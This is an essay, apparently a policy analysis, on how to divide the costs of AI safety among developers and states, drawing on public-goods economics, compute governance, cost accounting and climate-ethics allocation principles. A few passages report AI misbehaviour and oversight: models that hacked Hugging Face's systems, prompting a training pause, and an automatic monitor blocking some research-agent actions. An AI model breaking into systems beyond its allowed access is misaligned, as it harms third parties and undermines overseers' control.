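# Dividing the Costs of AI Risk Mitigation Among Developers and States

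## Why the costs of AI safety have to be divided

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities also bring risks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including people losing control of a system) and systemic risks (such as disruption of labour markets).

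Reducing any of these risks has a mitigation cost, which is what someone spends or gives up to lower the risk, as distinct from the harm if the risk comes true. A developer that tests a model for two extra months before release pays the testers and loses two months of sales. Hardware that is running safety experiments cannot serve customers at the same time. A government that wants to check what companies tell it has to hire people who understand the models. Dividing these costs means deciding how much each company and state bears.

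Hardly anyone has settled how to divide the costs of AI safety. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most risk management remains voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company therefore still decides largely for itself how much to spend on safety, and simple arithmetic suggests that it will spend too little.

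### The arithmetic of too little safety

Suppose a developer can pay for successive rounds of research into a fault that lets criminals misuse its model. In this invented example, each round costs $10 million. The first round lowers the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) by $100 million, and later rounds lower it by less. The developer would bear one fifth of any harm, through lost business and legal damages, and strangers would bear the rest.

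| Round of research, $10 million each | Expected harm avoided, everyone | Expected harm avoided, the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $3 million |
| 5 | $8 million | $1.6 million |

Four rounds are worth more than they cost, but the developer pays for only two, because the third would cost it $10 million and bring it $6 million. A careful, well-informed developer could make the same choice. Nobody pays for rounds three and four, which together would have prevented $45 million of harm for $20 million.

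Harm to strangers from AI is an external cost, which is harm or risk of harm that someone imposes on others without paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to pollution in this respect. It adds that companies may underinvest in prevention when the consequences come long after the decision.

Five states of equal size in the developer's place would each suffer a fifth of the harm. Because the researchers publish their results, every state benefits no matter which one pays. A government would have reason to fund the first two rounds alone, since it would spend $20 million and spare its residents $32 million of harm. But the other four states would get the same benefit for nothing, so each government would rather let another pay. After those two rounds, no government would fund the third alone. If all five split the bill, however, rounds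 three and four would cost each state $4 million and spare it $9 million of harm. Dividing the costs makes economic sense because it gives all five states reason to fund safeguards that none would buy alone.

Published safety research is an example of what economists call a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the usual two conditions in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: nobody can exclude others from the good, and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate and a low risk of world war also qualify. Parties can free-ride on such goods, enjoying them while others pay. Safety research seems especially prone to this because, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), its costs are fixed and come up front, while much of its benefit spills over to other firms. This is the standard argument for public research grants.

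A company can keep a safety technique secret for a while, and some safety work also makes the product better. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which can improve oversight and also help developers build more capable systems. A developer therefore has a private reason to pay for such work and keep the results to itself.

How serious free-riding is also depends on how contributions combine. One rich payer may be enough to fund a single breakthrough, such as a method of proving that a system will behave as intended, but common testing standards need many contributors. Monitoring, which Blomquist and colleagues compare to disease surveillance, depends most on the weakest contributor, because unsafe development in one badly supervised country can endanger all the others. A wealthy state may therefore do better to pay for a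 poorer neighbour's inspectors than to add more of its own.

### Competition makes it worse, and fear may help

The only sacrifice discussed so far is money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must accept a constraint. AI safety involves both. The constraint is to train, build or deploy less, or later, than a developer or state otherwise would. A company that accepts this constraint may lose its market as well as money, whereas one that pays for research loses only what it spends.

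Gan tries to separate the two losses with a model in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A company that was impatient and ignored the two thirds of the danger that falls on its two rivals, but had no other reason to hurry, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. The companies in the model still refuse the delay, and Gan attributes the rest of their haste to the prize for arriving first.

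The exact split is not reliable, because Gan assumed the racing speed and then fitted the pull of the prize to reproduce it. The prize therefore accounts for whatever the other motives leave unexplained. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of the prize reproduces the assumed speed. The prize still matters for anyone designing a charge, because even a charge that made each company count the whole industry's losses would leave the prize in place, and with it some of the reason to hurry.

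Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful and find that free-riding is not inevitable. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and while the leader's capability is ahead of the state of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a firm that cares only about profit has reason to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. However, firms have this incentive to wait only when they expect the disaster to ruin them, and the incentive weakens if they can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

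States have similar motives. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages. Blomquist and colleagues add that a cautious state may fear that a competitor will spend as much on offensive systems as it spends on safety.

### Why compute comes into it

Raising money for a public good is hard because nobody can withhold it from those who refuse to pay. A government that wants developers to contribute needs control over something it can measure and, if necessary, cut off. Many proposals focus on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems, or the number of calculations these perform. Compute governance means controlling or monitoring compute to oversee AI development.

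*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic case for governing AI through computing power. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a chip running one company's calculation is unavailable to another's. Whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 high-end chips that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Much AI development also runs on rented machines, and cloud providers already meter that use for billing.

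A few companies supply most advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced class of chips, and Samsung had the rest. In the following years Nvidia had an estimated share of more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. These shares may have changed since, but they explain why a rule aimed at a handful of firms looked workable.

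Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is running, and inspecting its workloads raises privacy and trade-secret concerns. As algorithms improve, the same capability requires fewer chips, and a small specialised model may be dangerous without reaching a compute threshold. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so compute controls restrict training much more effectively than use. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls.

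### Who is at the table, and who is not

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, though each law or proposal sets its own threshold for which companies count. They decide how much to test their models and how fast to develop them, and they know the most about the risks. Chip makers and cloud providers supply the compute. They can measure and withhold it, but they would lose sales if it were limited.

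An AI company's customers include people who use its chatbot and firms that build products on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer clients. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agencies' reputations suffer. Safety work by the model's supplier helps every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may do too little. Tsoy's economic model covers everyday errors like this but leaves out catastrophes.

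States that host developers stand to gain the commercial and military advantages of AI, and they can regulate and tax those developers. States that only use AI can do neither, though a serious failure would affect them too. Blomquist and colleagues also report a worry among developing countries that safety requirements written elsewhere will slow their access to the technology. They warn that calling safety a global good can blur the responsibility of the few companies and states best placed to provide it.

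Future people have the weakest position because they cannot bargain, vote or sue. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats a warning that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and that risk assessments rarely value the existence of future generations. Any division of costs that the present parties agree on can leave some of the risk to future people.

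### Performing, paying and bearing

People who argue about who should pay for AI safety often have different questions in mind. They may be asking who carries out a safety measure, who pays for it first, or who bears the cost in the end, once prices and plans have adjusted, which economists call incidence.

Suppose a law requires a developer to have outsiders test its model, which costs $10 million. The testers do the work and the developer pays them. If the developer then recovers $6 million by raising its prices, its customers bear $6 million of the cost and its owners bear $4 million. If a government had paid for the tests from general taxation, the same testers would have done the same work, but taxpayers would have borne the cost, and many of them may never use the product.

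The form of a charge also affects how much firms sell. In Tsoy's economic model, a fee for each unit of text raises the cost of every sale, so the firms that build on the AI model sell less. A flat subscription takes money from them without changing how much they sell.

It is easy to go wrong here, as Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows with computing power in place of money. His imaginary developer puts 50 per cent of its compute into research on stronger models, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. Extra compute for safety has to come out of one of the other two shares. Taking it from customers costs them service at once. Taking it from research sounds like making the developer pay, but customers then wait longer for better models, and also for the hardware that research would have released on finishing. Which source costs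 customers less depends on how much of that hardware could serve them afterwards. (The model measures costs only in lost service to customers, so it cannot say what the owners lose.)

### A dispute about the total

Some governments and researchers think the catastrophic risks are too small or too uncertain to justify large costs. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts the risk at the very low end of expert estimates. A government may also take the risks seriously but worry more about a rival getting more capable systems first. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

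Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society unprotected. Economic models do not resolve it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports one estimate that it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure of at least 10 per cent of consumption, even using LeCun's low estimate of the risk. Both results depend on weighing a modest probability against an enormous loss. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* also questions whether a superintelligence with the wrong aims would harm people at all, and anyone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept either figure.

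Parties can agree on shares even if they disagree about the total, because a one-fifth share can apply to a small budget or a large one. But they will sign a formula much more readily for a small bill than for an open-ended one, so the first step is to list the costs and put at least rough figures on them. The next is to choose a principle for the shares, such as contribution to the risk or ability to pay. Governments can then collect from developers by making them pay for their own safety work, by charging fees and taxes for shared work, through liability and insurance pools, or with compute permits that holders may trade. States have to divide the bill for international monitoring among themselves, and they also have to divide the restraint, which is harder. Climate negotiators have faced versions of many of these problems with emissions, and a comparison makes most sense after the AI schemes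 have been described. Judging who should pay requires all of these steps, so it comes last.

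## Listing the costs and estimating them

Dividing the costs of AI safety requires a list that counts each cost once. The list used here has five entries. It excludes fines and taxes because they only move money from one party to another; the cost is what a government buys with that money. It also excludes harm after an accident, because liability and insurance deal with that separately.

| Cost | What to count | A likely mistake |
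|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety work | Salaries, and compute for safety research, testing and monitoring | Leaving out staff because compute is easier to measure |
| Audits and legal compliance | Fees of auditors and lawyers, and the time developers' staff spend helping them | Counting one test both as safety work and as an audit |
| Public oversight bodies | Staff, compute and secure premises | Counting a developer's fee and also the salaries it pays for |
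| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Inspectors, analysts and checks on where chips are | Including everything an export-control agency does |
| Restraint | Sales, services and progress that come later or never | Counting rent that the developer owes anyway |

Some of these costs are much easier to measure than others. A developer can meter its compute and a government can publish its budget, but nobody can directly measure the sales a developer would have made by releasing a model six months earlier.

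### Developers' own spending

About 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. The figure comes from Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of three measurements meant to let the public follow what happens inside such companies.

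The figure is rough because, as Gan notes, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company considers the estimate conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make later estimates easier to trust.

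Press reports give a second figure of about 12 per cent but disagree about what it means. Mint and Business Today link it to AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent for safety monitoring. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Six per cent of $5.93 billion is $356 million for the half-year, or roughly $700 million a year. The true amount could differ substantially, because the measured week fell just after that half-year, the total includes everyday internal use of Claude, and the compute bill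 had quadrupled in a year.

The same $356 million is 6 per cent of research compute, about 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute and about 2 per cent of its revenue. The base therefore matters when comparing the 6 per cent with two older targets that Gan cites.

| Figure | Share of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent, measured by Anthropic | Compute used for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 | Safety work |
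| 20 per cent, pledged by OpenAI in 2023 | Compute it had secured by then | Four years | Keeping systems far more capable than people under human direction |
| At least one third, urged by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in 2024 | Budgets for AI research and development | No end date | Safety and ethical use |

OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge covered only the compute it had already secured, so it was smaller than it sounds. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 20 per cent of the original stock is only 2.5 per cent of the stock three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge.

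The call for a third has not become normal practice either, if Anthropic is representative. A third of its spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 would have been almost $2 billion, more than five times the estimate above. Including staff costs might narrow the gap, but outsiders can't tell by how much unless Anthropic publishes them.

### Audits, public bodies and inspections

The controls and audits promised in the White House Accord cost more than the auditors' fees because they also require internal teams and a board committee. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Its engineers will have to explain systems to them, and its security staff will have to protect whatever the evaluators can see.

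Much of this cost is the same for large and small companies, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. Adding up separate estimates for each law would overstate the total, since one set of test results may satisfy several regulators.

The costs of public bodies are easier to estimate because their budgets appear in government accounts, but these bodies do different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces rules for general-purpose models and also promotes the use of AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and funds research, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with companies on voluntary tests and standards. Before comparing their budgets, an allocator should exclude spending on promotion and separate research from enforcement. A state that funds research others can use has a better claim to credit than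 one that pays only to enforce its own law.

The cost of monitoring chips and data centres depends on a few large unknowns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new agency visits 50 data centres four times a year at $100,000 a visit, for $20 million. It employs 100 analysts at $300,000 each, for $30 million, and checks the location of two million chips at $10 a chip, for $20 million. The total is $70 million a year. An error in the cost of location checks would matter most. If each check cost $50, the total would rise to $150 million, whereas doubling the price of a visit would add only $20 million. A trial on a few thousand chips would therefore improve the estimate more than a careful study of inspectors' travel.

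### Counting only the difference

The figures so far are totals, but a fair division should usually be based on incremental cost, which is the cost with a safety measure minus the cost without it. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a system that monitors its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Without a safety rule, it would still have spent $30 million on a simpler system, because runaway agents would damage its own software. The incremental cost is therefore $20 million. If the better system also saves $8 million in repairs, the incremental cost falls to $12 million.

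Anthropic runs this kind of monitoring on its research agents. An automatic monitor checks every action they take, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Human reviewers see about 50 of the most serious cases a week. The monitoring protects both outsiders and Anthropic's own systems from misbehaving agents. Only Anthropic could say how much of it the company would have paid for anyway, and its answer might depend on whether someone was offering to reimburse the rest.

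The first difficulty is that some safety work also improves the product. In Gan's model, a regulator has to fix the shares of compute for research, safety and customers before knowing how well safety research works. If safety work does not make models more capable, this lack of knowledge does little harm. At the main budget Gan studies, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under a fully informed regulator choosing from the same kinds of rule. If safety work does make models more capable, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because customers lose less from the work than the regulator assumed and the same budget would have allowed more of it.

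The other difficulty is relabelling. On the figures above, each percentage point of Anthropic's research compute was worth about $59 million in half a year. If a law required a company of that size to raise its safety share from 6 to 10 per cent, the company could comply by reclassifying $237 million of ordinary testing and security as safety, without making anyone safer. Auditors would struggle to catch this, because Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and not by individual workload. A company that expects reimbursement for extra spending could also cut its safety budget just before the year that regulators will use as the baseline.

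Outsiders can look for relabelling in what a company publishes, though this is weak evidence. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke estimated the share of safety work among three developers' publications and found a falling trend for Anthropic. The data, described in *safety blogs*, were 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model sorted them by title alone. Finke considers the biggest flaw to be that every item counts equally, whether it took a weekend or a year. A company could also raise its share by publishing more short safety posts.

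Gan suggests measuring how much a piece of safety work lowers the assessed danger. That would be much better than counting papers or chips, but it requires a reliable assessment of danger. Until one exists, a regulator could define the eligible work before any money is at stake and let evaluators inspect a random sample of computing jobs.

### Why delay is the hardest cost to price

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused one type of training for models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model because of security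 concerns.

Anthropic's accounts show why such a pause is hard to price. The company spends about $230 million a week on training, research and internal use. Stopping all three for two weeks and leaving the machines idle would waste about $460 million. But Anthropic has more demand from customers than it can serve, so it could use the machines to serve them instead. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 for every dollar of compute spent on paying customers. Additional customers would probably bring in less, but even one dollar for each dollar of compute would cover the cost of the machines during the pause.

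Anthropic keeps most of its compute in research while customers wait. Gan infers that the company values research compute above the revenue it could earn by serving customers with it, and that part of this value lies in staying ahead of rivals. A developer that paused alone would lose that part, and the loss would not appear in any accounts. If all developers paused together, none would fall behind the others. That may be why Anthropic will not slow down alone, if the blogger thezvi reads the company correctly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

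The cost to society is different again. When one company falls behind, another moves ahead, so the loss of position largely cancels out across the industry. What remains is that everyone gets better models later. (States face a further complication, because a lead can also strengthen them in negotiations.)

Companies can hold back on risky AI research without leaving their computers idle. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move computing power and staff from it to serving customers or safety research. The cost of holding back then depends on how useful the computers are for that other work.

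Even the length of a delay is not proportional to the cut that causes it. In Gan's scenario, halving the compute for capability research throughout an 18-month race delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the developer's total compute keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. The choice of period can also make a cost look large or trivial. Gan allows customers to lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would receive during the race, which is less than 0.4 per cent of what they would receive over five years. Any estimate of the cost of delay should therefore state the period it covers.

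Long contracts also make costs harder to estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80 per cent of this spending is either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By contrast, Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

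Later totals are higher, but they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that a widely reported $807 billion estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half due through 2030.

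Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it pauses, so they should not be added to the cost of a pause. The contracts matter because they keep Anthropic from saving rent during a pause. Suppose a developer rents machines for $100 million a month and stops using them for six months. Cancelling at 90 days' notice would save it about $300 million in rent, so the pause costs about $300 million more if the contract doesn't allow cancellation.

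An opinion piece on Common Dreams argues that such commitments give companies a strong incentive not to pause, even when their own safety researchers recommend it. It calls for the US financial regulator to make Anthropic disclose whether its contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. That disclosure would be more useful for estimating the cost of a delay than another estimate of the total.

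### What reducing the risk might be worth

A list of costs cannot show how much safety is worth buying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what people alive today should be willing to pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The earlier estimate of at least 1 per cent of national income comes from this paper. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $850 a person each year, or nearly $300 billion in all.

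Jones starts from the value that US agencies use when they write safety rules, about $10 million for each life saved. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual output per person of about $85,000. People can spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

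Money cannot remove all the risk, so Jones also makes assumptions about how much it can remove. In the main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. This case gives no weight to future generations.

The calculation then runs as follows. After ten years, a typical 40-year-old has 30 of 40 remaining years left, so the life at stake is worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of average consumption once Jones discounts the future. Multiplying 120 by the 1 per cent risk, and by the half of it that money can remove, gives 0.6 of a year's GDP. Call this W. If a year's GDP removes a fraction *e* of the removable risk and the danger is *T* years away, Jones's approximation for the best share of GDP to spend each year is:

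share ≈ W − 1 / (*e* × *T*)

With *e* at one half and *T* at ten years, this gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 per cent. The approximation fails for shares that large, because it ignores the fact that each further sacrifice hurts more and achieves less. Jones's full equation allows for both and gives 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

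| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
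| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs it was worth spending at least 1 per cent, and in 33 per cent it was worth spending nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These results look too high given their inputs. In the main case, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the sacrifice in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent reduces risk by only about 42 cents' worth, and the best amount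 to spend in the main case is zero.

The argument for spending still holds with less cautious inputs. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for the existential risk, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged and the units consistent, the equation gives about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The first dollar is also worthwhile at the original 1 per cent risk if one future generation is counted. But the claim that spending 1 per cent of GDP is justified under most assumptions needs checking before anyone bases a budget on it. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats that claim, though Jones was cautious about the exact figure when speaking to Gilson (2026).

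The model also treats the whole population as a single payer, so even a reliable total would not settle how much each developer or state should pay. Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

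## Choosing a principle and calculating shares

Once developers or states agree on a list of shared costs, they still have to split the bill. For that they need an allocation principle, which is a reason for giving one party a larger share than another, and an allocation base, which is the measured quantity from which they calculate the shares. The arithmetic is the same whatever they choose:

payment = total cost × (the party's base ÷ the sum of all the parties' bases)

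If compute is the base, a developer with half of the compute pays half of the bill. Only proportions enter the formula, so the units don't matter, and an error that doubles every figure doesn't change what anyone pays.

Most reasons for preferring one base to another come from the debate about climate change, in which philosophers have long asked who should pay for a danger that some countries did much more than others to cause. Five principles account for most of their answers.

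| Principle | Reason for a larger share | Base for a developer | Base for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk | It caused more of the problem | Compute, adjusted for risk | Risk from the developers it hosts |
| Benefit received | It gains more | Profit from AI | Gains from AI, or harm avoided |
| Ability to pay | It can spare the money more easily | Revenue or profit | National income |
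| Equal shares | None: everyone counts the same | One per company | One per state, or population |
| Past use | It had planned around what it already used | Compute in an earlier year | Compute in an earlier year |

The last row works differently from the others, because governments normally use past use to hand out permits and not to divide a bill.

### Contribution to the risk

In *Global environment and international inequality*, the philosopher Henry Shue begins with the rule, which parents everywhere teach their children, that you should clean up your own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes that cost more than they are worth, but Shue thinks fairness matters at least as much. People who impose costs on others without their consent gain an unfair advantage, and those others may demand that they carry an extra burden at least as large as that advantage. Noema's *Your AI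 Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same rule to AI companies, which would have to pay for the harm they cause.

Shue's rule applies to damage already done. The "polluter pays" principle that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974 applies only to future pollution and requires polluters to include its cost in their prices. Shue considers the OECD principle much weaker. For AI, it covers most of what matters, since developers have no equivalent of a century of accumulated emissions.

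For greenhouse gases, the natural basis for dividing costs is each country's share of the gas that has built up in the atmosphere. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a unit of compute can be harmless or dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several weaknesses of training compute as a measure of risk. Different kinds of model need very different amounts, the figure leaves out how widely people use the finished model, and developers have been moving compute from training to running their models. The report concludes that training compute works best as an inexpensive first filter for finding developers that need closer attention. Calculating shares requires a better measure, because each company's share depends on how much more dangerous it is than the others.

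A risk weight is a multiplier meant to close this gap by raising or lowering what a developer owes according to an assessment of its safeguards. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes such multipliers for compute permits, so that a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) scales a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry and one for its reach into other systems. Both proposals draw on banking regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

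Shue's reasoning about coal-burning factories implies that a developer owes its ordinary share of the cost of dealing with a weakness in its model, even if nobody could have foreseen it. The factories' owners had no idea what carbon dioxide would do to the climate. Shue argues that it would be unfair to punish them, for example by demanding two or three times the cost of the damage, but fair to hold them responsible for the damage itself, because people who break something and expect others to clean it up are treating the others as servants. By the same reasoning, a penalty on top of the developer's share would require some further fault, such as ignoring a warning.

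Caney (2005) argues in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* that the polluter-pays principle is appealing but incomplete, and that it has to rest on a broader theory of justice and rights. If a company that caused a fifth of the risk has gone bankrupt, for example, someone else has to pay its share, and the principle does not determine who.

### Two hard cases for contribution

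A developer whose model could help criminals build a weapon can say that it has harmed nobody so far, but it has already caused some of the mitigation costs being shared. Evaluators have to test the model, and inspectors have to watch the data centre that runs it, even if the harm never comes.

The natural base in this case is expected harm. Suppose one developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm this year, and another's has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion. Their expected harms are $100 million and $20 million, so they would split a $60 million testing bill into $50 million and $10 million. But nobody knows such probabilities well. If assessors had overestimated the first developer's risk tenfold, the correct bills would have been $20 million and $40 million. An error of that size is plausible for a kind of accident that has never happened. This is a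 good reason to use a few broad risk categories instead of precise estimates, and to avoid giving any model a weight of zero. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* sets a minimum reach factor for highly capable models, so that a model locked inside a test environment does not count as free of risk.

The other hard case is a developer whose published research lets other people build dangerous systems. Suppose a company publishes a training method, and a criminal group uses it to build a system that attacks hospitals. The attack required both the paper and the criminals, so each party seems responsible for all the harm, and the two contributions add up to 200 per cent. The share formula would reduce the total to 100 per cent by charging each party half, but hardly anyone would call that fair.

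If other researchers would have found the published method six months later, the company that published it contributed at most six months of extra danger. Its paper may also have reduced the danger by helping people who build defences. A charge on publication would also fall on safety research, which is already in short supply.

The case for charging is stronger when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training. If a model stays on the developer's servers, evaluators can judge it with the developer's monitoring and refusals in place. Suppose a training run used 10 units of compute and the model would have a risk weight of 0.5 on the developer's servers but 2 as a download. Releasing it would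 raise the developer's base from 5 to 20. A base of plain compute would be 10 either way, and a base of revenue might even fall to zero if the developer gives the model away.

Most people who misuse a model will never volunteer to pay for mitigation. The answers of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggest that primary responsibility should stay with the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern them, while others add further layers of defence. The survey could not establish how best to hold each of them accountable. Shue accepts that nobody should answer for the acts of a completely unrelated person. A developer that releases a model to win users is connected to what they do with it, though a researcher who publishes a paper on a general method may not be. It therefore seems reasonable to include released models in the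 base for calculating shares and leave out ordinary papers.

### Benefit received

Some people gain from a risky activity without causing it. Shue compares two babies born in 1975, one in Belgium and one in Bangladesh. Neither has emitted anything, but the Belgian can expect better medical care, schooling and living standards because earlier Belgians industrialised. Shue uses this to explain why present generations in rich countries cannot disown their predecessors' emissions. The same reasoning supports a separate principle, that those who benefit should pay even if they did nothing wrong. A chip maker that trains no frontier models would owe nothing if shares were based on contribution to the risk, but it would owe something under this principle because the race to build those models increases its sales.

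The natural base is profit from AI, or a state's total gains from it. Developers could argue that customers should share the cost because they benefit too. Shue responds to a similar argument about poor countries, which gained medicines and technologies from industrialisation elsewhere. Those countries mostly paid for what they received, often by going into debt, so in Shue's view they owe nothing more for it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a customer who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 to her still gains $80. But invoices don't show that gain, which is a practical reason to start with profits.

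Benefit can also mean protection from harm. Suppose three states share an inspection scheme that costs $50 million and spares them expected harm of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. If they divided the cost in proportion to harm avoided, they would pay $30 million, $15 million and $5 million, and each would avoid harm worth twice its payment. With equal shares of almost $17 million, the third state would pay more than the harm it avoids and would probably stay out. Dividing by harm avoided leaves every member better off whenever the total harm avoided exceeds the cost, which none of the other four principles can guarantee.

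The drawback of this guarantee is that victims pay. A poor country with old, easily hacked software may gain the most from other people's safeguards, although it did nothing to create the danger. It might agree to pay because the alternative is worse, but that shows only that it has little choice. The harm a state avoids is therefore useful for checking whether it will join, but is a poor guide to what it ought to pay.

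### Ability to pay

Shue's second argument is that when all members of a group are bound to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Shue doubts that this principle can be derived from a more basic one, and defends it by showing what happens under a flat rate.

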